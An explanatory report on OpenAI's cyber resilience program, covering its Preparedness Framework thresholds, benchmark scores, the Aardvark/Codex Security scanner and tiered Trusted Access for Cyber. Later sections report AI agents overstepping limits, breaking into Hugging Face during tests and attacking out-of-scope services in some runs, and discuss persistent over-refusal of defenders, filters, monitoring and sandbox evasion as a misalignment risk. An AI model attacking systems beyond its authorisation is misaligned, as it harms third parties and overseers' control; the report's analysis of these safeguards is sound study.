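# OpenAI's cyber resilience program: Aardvark, trusted access and the Frontier Risk Council

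## Why OpenAI prepared for dangerous cyber capability, and its plan of December 2025

OpenAI's cyber resilience program aims to keep its AI models from helping people break into computer systems, while making the same models useful to defenders. The program dates from *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a post of 10 December. In it, the company warned that its coming models might be capable of serious cyberattacks and described the safeguards it would put around them. It also announced a trusted access program for vetted defenders, an advisory group called the Frontier Risk Council, and wider use of Aardvark, an agent that finds and patches software flaws.

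A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so no fix exists and even a fully updated system is exposed. Known vulnerabilities usually carry a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue. Security people train and compete on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which they must break into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Nearly all of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. Finding a vulnerability in a web server takes much the same work whether the person intends to fix it or exploit it.

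### The two thresholds

OpenAI uses a set of rules called the Preparedness Framework to decide how dangerous a model is and what to do about it. The rules date from December 2023. OpenAI recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that this was well before its models came near the capabilities in question. The version that applied in late 2025 was *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and it concerns only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

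A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two ways of doing so: "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". (A hardened target is one whose owner has deliberately closed off the easy ways in.)

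The threshold for Critical is much higher. A model with tools meets it if it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of well-defended critical systems in actual use, without human help. It also qualifies if, starting from no more than a broad goal, it can invent a new way of attacking a hardened target and carry out the attack from start to finish. OpenAI first gave a model this rating in September 2026, when it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*.

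Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm from misuse, and it must protect the model from theft during development. Large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which the model does harm of its own accord. This is because a model that can hack its way out of sandboxes and evade monitoring could undermine OpenAI's means of tracking every other risk. For Critical models, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, although Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity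 risk, company says* (2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe for public release.

The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the April version's High threshold as vague well before December. It objected to the word "automating" because AI might give human hackers an enormous boost long before it automated their work, which would be frightening enough. It also called the Critical threshold extremely high. But it judged cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that stay on a company's own servers, since small abuses would probably come to light before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model.

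The December post defines High differently, as models able to "develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or to "meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". This definition is stricter than the framework's on exploits. The framework requires only "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, which could include old, catalogued flaws that many organisations have never patched, whereas the post requires zero-days that work remotely against good defences. The post is looser on operations, because a model that *assists* a human team would qualify, while the framework refers to automating the operation from end to end. This second change partly addresses the critics' complaint. The post also drops the idea of scale, which is central to the original definition, and adds stealth.

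OpenAI said in the same post that it would measure High by the framework, so the April text presumably applies. The company's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, kept the language of bottlenecks and automation and listed stealthy campaigns among the examples. Still, someone who read only the December post would have had a somewhat wrong idea of the threshold for High.

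### From 27% to 76%

OpenAI cited two scores as evidence that its models were getting close to the threshold. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 27% on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model built for long programming tasks, scored 76% in November.

According to the system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, the company used publicly available challenges in both cases. They covered web applications, reverse engineering, attacks on running programs, cryptography and miscellaneous problems. OpenAI gave the model a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed and let it run commands. The model made sixteen attempts at each challenge, and the reported figure is pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds.

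Pass@12 is a generous measure. If a model had the same one-in-nine chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt, its expected pass@12 would be 1 − (1 − 1/9)^12, or about 76%. Real challenges differ in difficulty, so this isn't an estimate of what Codex-Max could do in one try, but it shows that a model can score 76% while failing most of its attempts. Those failures matter a lot if each one sets off an alarm, but may not matter to an attacker who can retry unnoticed.

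The two scores are roughly comparable. The scoring rule is the same, but in the GPT-5 card OpenAI described over 100 challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level, while in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) it reported only the professional ones. OpenAI didn't specify in the December post which level the 27% refers to. The models differ more than the tests do. Codex-Max can compress its own working history and carry on, a process called compaction, and OpenAI let it work across as many as ten context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Hacking generates long logs and many dead ends, which fill a window quickly. OpenAI named this ability to keep working as one of the main causes of the improvement.

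An outside test supports this. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, ran its own challenges on Codex-Max but had little time to experiment with compaction. It found no improvement over GPT-5 and, if anything, a slight decline.

| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CTF challenges, pass@12 | 27% | 76% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks, scenarios that both models attempted | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
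| Irregular, easy challenges | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Irregular, medium challenges | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Irregular, hard challenges | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Most likely, the jump was real but came mostly from the model's ability to keep working for longer, with little change in what it could work out within a single context window. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios much the same, calling the ability to work for extended periods the "forcing function" behind the warning.

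The 27% score may also have understated GPT-5's ability. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, ran the model inside their company's automated penetration-testing system, which supplies specialised tools and a coordinator that directs a team of agents. The pass rate on their internal benchmark rose to 79%, from 55% with the best earlier combination of models, and the system broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time. XBOW sells this system, so its results call for some caution, but OpenAI had also warned in the GPT-5 card that its own results were probably lower bounds. If so, part of the rise to 76% may reflect OpenAI's tests better measuring what a well-equipped attacker could already get from GPT-5.

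A CTF score doesn't measure most of what a real attack requires. According to OpenAI, the challenges test isolated skills along prepared attack paths. They don't test whether a model can run a phishing operation, disguise its behaviour, adapt when defenders respond, or navigate a real company's messy data. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required advanced exploits, automation of the whole attack, and consistency, so it also used two other tests.

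One was CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real web-application vulnerabilities. The model got one attempt at each vulnerability and could not see the source code. Codex-Max did better than its predecessors but fell short of the consistency OpenAI requires for a High rating. The other was the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks in which the model must chain several steps together. Codex-Max passed six of the eight scenarios it attempted, passed a seventh only through an unintended misconfiguration, and failed the hardest. The networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones. OpenAI considered excellence on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. In November, its Safety Advisory Group recommended against rating Codex-Max High and asked for harder tests and faster investment in safeguards.

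### Planning for High without declaring it

When OpenAI wrote in December that it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'", it did not believe that any of its models had done so. A High rating follows a formal review and requires OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before release. Planning for High means building and testing those safeguards in advance, so that a surprising result doesn't delay a finished model's release while they are built. Under the framework, OpenAI was already supposed to start such work once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, and it had said in the Codex-Max card that it expected a model to cross one soon.

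OpenAI had gone further in biology. As a precaution, it released GPT-5 under the High biological safeguards while conceding that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In the cyber announcement, OpenAI did not rate any model, and Axios noted that it gave no date for the first such rating. The commitment was sensible but hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not say in the post which protections already applied to which model.

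### The layers

OpenAI argued for using many safeguards at once because security knowledge is widespread and almost every field depends on software. In its view, withholding that knowledge would hurt many legitimate users, and limiting it to vetted people would exclude many who need it. Neither approach would be enough alone, so the company proposed "defense in depth", an old security principle in which an attacker who gets past one barrier meets another.

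The bottom layer consists of controls on systems and access. Access controls determine who can reach a model or the systems around it. Infrastructure hardening makes those systems harder to break into, and egress controls restrict what can leave a network. OpenAI added monitoring, threat intelligence and a program against abuse by insiders. The post has little detail on any of these, but Codex, the company's programming agent, illustrates how an egress control works. In the cloud version, the agent runs in an isolated container with no network access by default, so if someone tricks it into stealing data, it has nowhere to send it. The user can turn on network access and limit it to chosen sites.

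OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests that would enable clear abuse while still helping with defence and education. For Codex-Max, it generated artificial examples of malware-related requests, with matching code and settings, and taught the model when to refuse and when to give only defensive information. The model then refused every request in a test set written by OpenAI's policy experts. This is a good result, but the requests were plainly malicious and so easier to recognise. It shows little about how the model would respond to an attacker who claims to be testing their own company's server.

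For those cases OpenAI relies more on detection. It monitors use across its products for signs of malicious activity, and when something looks unsafe it can block the output, send the request to a safer or less capable model, or escalate the case for enforcement. Automated systems and human reviewers weigh the severity of the conduct, any legal requirements and whether the user has done it before. Monitoring has an advantage over refusal here because a series of requests can reveal a purpose that no single request does. The post contains no figures for how much abuse the system catches or how often it stops innocent users.

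OpenAI also hired outside red teams, specialists who play the attacker, to try to get past all of the defences together. Testing them together matters because layers can share a weakness. Three independent barriers that each let through one attack in ten would together let through only one in a thousand, but if all three fail on the same well-disguised request, the second and third add almost nothing. The framework calls for each safeguard to have a measure of effectiveness and a passing mark. OpenAI published neither in December, so the complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough still applied.

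The last part of the plan extended beyond OpenAI's own products. OpenAI expected that criminals might be able to misuse any leading model, whoever made it, so it was working through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit it had started with other leading AI developers in 2023. In their joint threat modelling, the members examine how an attacker could turn a given capability into a weapon, what currently holds back different kinds of attacker, and where a model would remove that obstacle. For example, a lone hobbyist may lack the skill to write an exploit, while a criminal gang may have the skill but lack the staff to attack a thousand companies at once, so a safeguard that hinders the hobbyist might hardly slow the gang. OpenAI also had an interest in common standards because its framework lets it relax its own requirements, under conditions, if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous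 model with weaker protection.

OpenAI admitted that these measures would leave gaps. It wrote that no system could guarantee to prevent misuse completely without badly damaging defensive work. This seems right, given how much offensive and defensive work overlap.

How much the gaps matter depends partly on how well the victims are defended. Matin told Axios that the brute-force attacks that long-running models make possible would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. OpenAI could not test that claim on its simulated networks, which had no defenders. Irregular's challenges in evading security controls came closer to testing it, and Codex-Max succeeded in 43% of attempts on average, which is some cause for concern. The December definition of High also includes help with *stealthy* intrusions, so Matin's point applies better to the models OpenAI already had than to the ones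 it was preparing for.

Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security company ThreatAware, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* that the warning showed the need to concentrate on basic protections. Many organisations lack the defences that Matin had in mind, and basic protections help them no matter whose model the attacker uses.

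## Aardvark, the agent that finds and patches software flaws

Aardvark was the only part of the December plan that OpenAI was already using. The company had announced the agent as a private beta on 30 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it ran on GPT-5 and had worked for several months on the company's own code and that of a few outside partners. To join, an organisation had to keep its code on GitHub's cloud service and agree to give feedback. In return, OpenAI promised in its *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form* not to train models on participants' code. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils Aardvark, an autonomous GPT-5 agent built to hunt software vulnerabilities* (2025) noted that the company gave no date for a general release.

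### How it works

Aardvark starts by reading a project's whole repository, which holds the code and the history of its changes. It uses this to write a threat model, which describes what the software has to protect and where an attacker might get in. For a hospital's booking system, the threat model might include a rule that patients may see only their own appointments. Failing to check who is requesting the data would then count as a vulnerability, although the same code would be harmless in a bus timetable.

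The agent then checks each new commit (a recorded change to the code) against the threat model and the rest of the repository, because a line that looks safe by itself may be dangerous in combination with code elsewhere. When a customer first connects a repository, Aardvark also scans past commits, so it can find old flaws.

Next, Aardvark tries to trigger each suspected flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no damage. Success is strong evidence that the flaw is real, but failure is weaker evidence against it because the sandbox may lack the database or settings the attack needs. OpenAI later said the agent runs this check "where possible" and that it works better if the customer supplies an environment tailored to the project. Finally, Codex writes a patch, Aardvark scans the patch, and a person decides whether to apply it.

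OpenAI contrasted this approach with fuzzing and software composition analysis. A fuzzer runs a program on many random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, which leaves little doubt that something is wrong. But a fuzzer misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a login that lets a user skip the second step. Software composition analysis lists the outside components that a project uses and looks them up in catalogues of known vulnerabilities. This takes few resources and works well for known flaws in those components, but it can't find new flaws or flaws in the project's own code.

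A fuzzer might have found some of the flaws Aardvark is credited with in its published discoveries, such as a memory error in a tool that comes with the encryption library GnuTLS. It would probably have missed the way Aardvark found around two-factor authentication in Gogs, a program for hosting code. However, a language model that looks for flaws by reading code can misread it and raise a false alarm.

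### What the 92% figure measures

In OpenAI's tests on "golden" repositories, Aardvark found 92% of the known and deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The announcement did not include the number of flaws, the share that were planted, or any other tool's score on the same code. OpenAI also said that it had reported numerous vulnerabilities to open-source projects, that ten of those vulnerabilities had received CVE identifiers, and that about 1.2% of commits in its testing introduced bugs.

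The 92% figure measures recall, the share of the flaws present that the tool finds. It doesn't account for false alarms, so a useless tool that flagged every commit would have a recall of 100%.

Because flawed commits are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of alerts wrong. OpenAI published no false-alarm rate, so this example assumes 1% for illustration. If 12 of 1,000 commits are flawed, a tool with 92% recall finds about 11 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 988, it adds about 10 false alarms, and only about half of its 21 alerts are real. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than one alert in five would be real.

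The true proportion of false alarms could be higher, because the 1.2% covers all bugs, many of which have nothing to do with security. If only one commit in 1,000 introduced a vulnerability, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about eleven false alarms for every real find. This is why the sandbox matters so much. If it removed nine in ten of the false alarms in the original example but kept every real find, the developer would get 12 alerts, 11 of them real.

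### From Aardvark to Codex Security

On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and began offering it to ChatGPT's Pro, business and education customers, free for the first month. Users could now edit the threat model, and when they corrected the severity of a finding, the agent could use the correction in later scans.

OpenAI reported that over the previous 30 days the tool had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in beta customers' repositories. It had produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, or roughly one finding per 106 commits. OpenAI did not report how many findings customers had confirmed.

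According to the same announcement, false positives fell by more than half during the beta, and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. These are relative figures, so they don't show how many alerts were still wrong. The false positive rate could have fallen from 80% to 39%, which would still waste much of a security team's time, or from 4% to 1.9%, which would let the team trust nearly every alert.

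CVEs are better evidence than raw findings because a CVE normally means that someone accepted the flaw as real and catalogued it. OpenAI counted fourteen by March. The Hacker News matched many of them to projects, and seven belonged to one project, Thorium. The sample is small next to 11,000 findings and rather lopsided, but flaws in customers' private code would not normally get a CVE.

OpenAI later reported much larger totals. By April, it counted 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities as fixed. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), posted on 22 June, reports scans of over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases since March. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic process had classified over 500,000 as fixed.

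The June figures apparently cover findings of every severity, so they can't be compared directly with April's. At the rate reported in March, 30 million commits would yield about 280,000 critical and high-severity findings, so the half million must include many less severe ones, unless the tool had started flagging far more. The 70,000 figure is more trustworthy because a person marked each finding. OpenAI didn't explain the automatic process, and a finding might also disappear because a developer deleted the code or the model missed the flaw the next time. OpenAI also didn't say how many findings users had rejected, which would have been the most useful figure.

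By June, Codex Security was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cyber-defence offering. In July OpenAI published the source code of a command-line version that developers can run automatically on proposed changes. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that only the outer program was open, and that OpenAI still limited the scanner behind it to approved customers. *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path* added that scans of a full repository might require membership of the company's program for vetted defenders.

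### Tests from outside OpenAI

Two groups published tests of Codex Security in October 2026, and both found recall well below 92%.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested code review tools on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They gave each tool the change and the surrounding code, without any hint about the flaw, and counted a flaw as found only if the tool explained its actual cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8% of the flaws when it ran in the ordinary Codex programming tool, but only 47.5% when it ran in Codex Security, which cost about five times as much.

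The specialised tool did worse mostly because it more often returned no findings at all. This happened for 72 of the changes, against 41 for the ordinary tool. A tool tuned to avoid false alarms would behave this way, and that might suit an overworked team. But Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, so their results don't show whether the specialised tool raised fewer of them. They also used a static scan, which examines code without running it, so they didn't test the full pipeline. Using a better model made more difference than using the specialised tool. GPT-6 Sol, running in the ordinary Codex tool, found 76.2%.

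The other test comes from Snyk, a competitor that sells a conventional code analyser. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026), all Snyk employees, ran several products on 20 web applications containing 108 vulnerabilities that an outside attacker could reach. In most cases a tool had to name the type of flaw and locate both the point where the attacker's data enters and the dangerous operation it reaches, each to within two lines.

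| Tool | Flaws matched, of 108 | Findings reported | Share of findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 21% |
| Claude Code's security review, with Opus 5 | 85 | 114 | 75% |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 21% |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 221 | 16% |
| Codex Security, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 13% |

The two-line rule lowered Codex Security's score because the tool often identified the right function but pointed a few lines above the dangerous operation. In one application it flagged the first line of a function when the flaw was six lines further down. With Sol, it located 80 of the 108 flaws when identifying the right file was enough to count. A developer who reads the whole function would probably see the problem anyway, so the 80 seems a better measure of its usefulness to human readers than the 34 counted under the two-line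 rule.

The last column is the closest to an outside measurement of false alarms, but it gives only a lower bound on accuracy, because an unmatched finding may be a real flaw reported on the wrong line or missing from the Snyk team's list. The team confirmed seven missing flaws by attacking the running applications, and Codex Security had reported all seven. Still, even 80 matches would be only 30% of Sol's 267 findings. Snyk has an interest in the ranking, and its staff had written four of the applications, but it published its data.

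The two results suggest that customers should not expect to catch nine flaws in ten. They don't disprove the 92% figure, which came from different code, an earlier model and OpenAI's own scoring.

### Open-source projects and the flood of reports

When Aardvark launched, OpenAI offered to scan selected non-commercial open-source repositories for free. In March 2026 it began admitting maintainers of such projects to a program, Codex for OSS, that gave them free ChatGPT accounts, code review and Codex Security. The maintainers of vLLM, software for running language models, used Codex Security to find and fix flaws.

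Maintainers didn't necessarily want more reports. OpenAI wrote in March that those it had spoken to complained of too many poor ones, which take time to check and dismiss. Many projects have little time for this. In its June post, OpenAI cited research from the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) described a "firehose" of findings from the latest models that mixed real vulnerabilities with plausible false positives.

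OpenAI first responded by having Codex Security favour high-confidence findings. In June it started Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits, a security company. OpenAI pays human researchers to check the findings, remove duplicates and test the patches before anything reaches a maintainer, and each project sets its own priorities. More than 30 projects signed up, among them cURL, Go and Python. Trail of Bits reported hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week.

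This seems the right response to the complaint, since it moves the sorting from volunteers to people OpenAI pays. But expert review can't grow as fast as scanning, and it covers a few dozen projects out of a vast number. Maintainers outside the program still have to deal with whatever other people's AI tools send. Also, the favourable accounts come from OpenAI and its partner.

OpenAI's rules for reporting flaws are also meant to ease the burden on maintainers. Many security researchers give a software maker a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish the flaw even if there is no fix. The *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) doesn't commit OpenAI to a deadline. OpenAI reports flaws privately, has a security engineer review every report that an automated system produces, and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are already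 using the flaw, if the maker doesn't respond or act diligently, or if the law or the public interest requires it.

In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI argued that AI would find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix properly. The case for disclosure deadlines is that they press slow software makers to act, and that a secret flaw remains dangerous because someone else may find it.

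Both considerations arose in October 2026 over PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in it through Patch the Planet. According to OpenAI's 21 October post *Patch the Planet*, Calif then led two months of private coordination to prepare fixes and protections. But another security company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second critical one. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reported that the PHP project brought its release forward after the vulnerabilities' identifiers leaked. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out.

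The PHP Foundation said work on one of the flaws was slow for months because the foundation needed consensus and had too few specialists. A deadline might have forced earlier decisions, but the shortage of specialists would have remained.

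## Access for vetted defenders, and the council meant to advise on its limits

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) relaxes some restrictions on its AI models for people and organisations the company has vetted. The restrictions were meant to prevent harm, but they had also got in the way of honest security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains why with the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from an attacker using somebody else's code.

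### One request, three levels of access

By mid-2026, ordinary users could expect help with code review and patching, which OpenAI's help pages listed among the uses of GPT-5.5 under standard safeguards. Access levels differ when a user then wants proof that a flaw is exploitable. Defenders need this proof to decide how urgent a flaw is and to check that a patch works.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a technology for building websites. For an ordinary user, an automatic filter may flag the conversation and suggest applying to TAC. If the request gets through, GPT-5.5 declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes a deliberately vulnerable server, an exploit to run against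 it, and instructions.

The user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 declines even for the verified defender. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version OpenAI trained to refuse less, builds the attack tool and tests it successfully on the local server.

A penetration test, an attack that the target's owner has commissioned, can use the same commands as a crime. OpenAI's policy therefore prohibits dual-use work if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. The model can't establish any of this from a request alone, so OpenAI relies on vetting users beforehand and monitoring their accounts afterwards.

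### From a pilot to Blue and Red

When OpenAI promised tiered access in December 2025, it was still deciding which capabilities to offer broadly. The TAC pilot began on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could get reduced restrictions by verifying their identity. According to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), this meant submitting a photo of a government ID to the company Persona. Researchers and teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program. OpenAI still barred everyone from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and conducting destructive or unauthorised testing. It also committed $10 million in API credits, which pay for use of its models, to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

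On 14 April OpenAI began expanding TAC to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes as a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions and some added abilities. One of these was binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code, as analysts often have to do with malware. Only customers in the highest tiers could use the model, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that they might not be able to use it with zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's requests.

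GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every test. Most verified defenders stayed on GPT-5.5 with looser filters, which still blocked credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping hidden access to a system), malware deployment and attacks on third parties. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on sign-in protections that resist phishing. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems had these protections.

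The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in June, was also slightly more capable. According to OpenAI, it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The security news site CyberMaterial reported that only about 30 partners had access at first.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the program into two tiers, which it described in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the outer filters, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval, gives access to specialised cyber models, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, for developing exploits and testing security. Customers in both tiers accept monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations. Since 1 September every individual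 account has also needed a hardware security key, a physical device used to sign in.

OpenAI released its latest model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. Researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI initially limited the model to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to the whole Red tier within weeks. By default, API requests must come from networks OpenAI has approved (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). At the same time, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers and created a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure.

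Vetting the customer doesn't stop the model from exceeding its instructions, and in July agents in OpenAI's own tests broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only what the researcher has authorised. It tested this by giving the model a hard task, surrounded by services that were easy to hack but out of bounds. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The older model's rate is worrying because customers had been using that model since August, although the test was designed to provoke such attacks.

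### What limits the model

In August OpenAI published results from an internal test of how often its models complete advanced cyber requests. The requests included developing exploit chains (attacks that combine several flaws), bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a system.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
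| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filters raised Sol's completion rate by half a percentage point. OpenAI didn't publish the number of requests, so that difference could be chance. Switching from Sol with Blue access to GPT-5.6-Cyber raised the rate by 93 points. A filter can only change the outcome when the model would otherwise have complied, and even without filters Sol failed to complete 98% of these requests. So on requests like these, the model's training limits what it completes far more than the filters do.

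Blue access may still be useful. OpenAI designed the test around requests that models tend to refuse, whereas Blue is meant to help with ordinary defensive work that the filters block by mistake. OpenAI published no completion rate for that work, so it's hard to say how much Blue helps.

The filters may also catch jailbreaks, which are requests phrased in a way that gets around the model's training. Blue customers don't have these filters, so OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring their accounts.

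The completion rate measures only whether a model responds, not how well it does security work. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but did worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the weaker result to the model sometimes writing shorter reports. On ExploitBench, a harder test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol did best within the standard limit of 300 turns. So a defender who mostly finds and fixes flaws probably loses little by staying on Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders.

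For Red customers, OpenAI has given up most of the protection that refusals provide. One of its August examples is a request for a tool that bypasses the prompts of Keychain, the Mac's password store, and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so a thief who has them may not need the password. Sol refused the request with and without filters, and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused it too, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A security tester may need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could also use it. OpenAI's rules still prohibit theft, but in May the company said its safeguards for verified defenders were also blocking credential theft, among other activities.

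### How widely to open the door

OpenAI argues that as many legitimate defenders as possible should have access to these capabilities. It wrote in April that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, with more of the process automated over time. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its October policy blueprint, adds that defenders have only a brief advantage before offensive capabilities spread. If that is right, slow manual vetting harms defenders, especially a small hospital or a lone maintainer with no contacts at OpenAI.

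The criteria are less objective than this suggests. On its help pages, OpenAI listed the intended use, risk considerations and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" among the factors in its decisions. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about the last factor, which seems likely to favour well-known organisations. Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee access to the specialised models, as jakubfras, an individual member of the program, noted in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*. The check also can't show whether someone has permission to test a particular system.

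Some honest defenders will still run into refusals. OpenAI acknowledged in August that security researchers had faced persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which they could use only after extra vetting. Customers can send details of a blocked defensive request to OpenAI's support team, though this may not help much during an attack. OpenAI hasn't published figures for how often its filters block legitimate work or how many applicants it turns down.

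The checks also reduce privacy. Applicants have to trust Persona with their identity documents, which may put off researchers who work under pseudonyms. TAC doesn't include zero data retention by default, so a company investigating an unfixed flaw in its own product may leave a record of it with OpenAI. OpenAI has a good reason to keep these records, since it can't easily detect misuse in requests it doesn't keep, but a collection of them would be valuable to an attacker.

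Stolen accounts are a more immediate danger. Hardware keys protect well against phishing, but not against an attacker who takes control of a computer after its owner has signed in, or an approved user who misuses the account. Software usually connects to an API with a secret string of characters. Without the approved-network rule for GPT-6 Cyber, a thief who copied that string could use it from anywhere.

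OpenAI said in April that when customers reach its models through another company, it might know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request. Its help pages therefore barred TAC customers from reselling their access or building it into products for outsiders. In June, however, it started a partner program that lets selected security companies offer trusted access through their own products. This could bring the models to many organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI must then rely partly on its partners to notice misuse.

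O'Shei (2026) raised a different objection in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*. He argued that vetted access helps companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no such budgets and must deal with what automated tools find. This is only partly fair, because OpenAI accepts individuals and offers Codex Security to selected maintainers, and Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, is among GPT-6 Cyber's early users. In September OpenAI also committed $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services, though not for open-source projects as such. It is harder to answer O'Shei's other point, that restricting access only buys time and maintainers will still need to cope when equally capable models become widely available.

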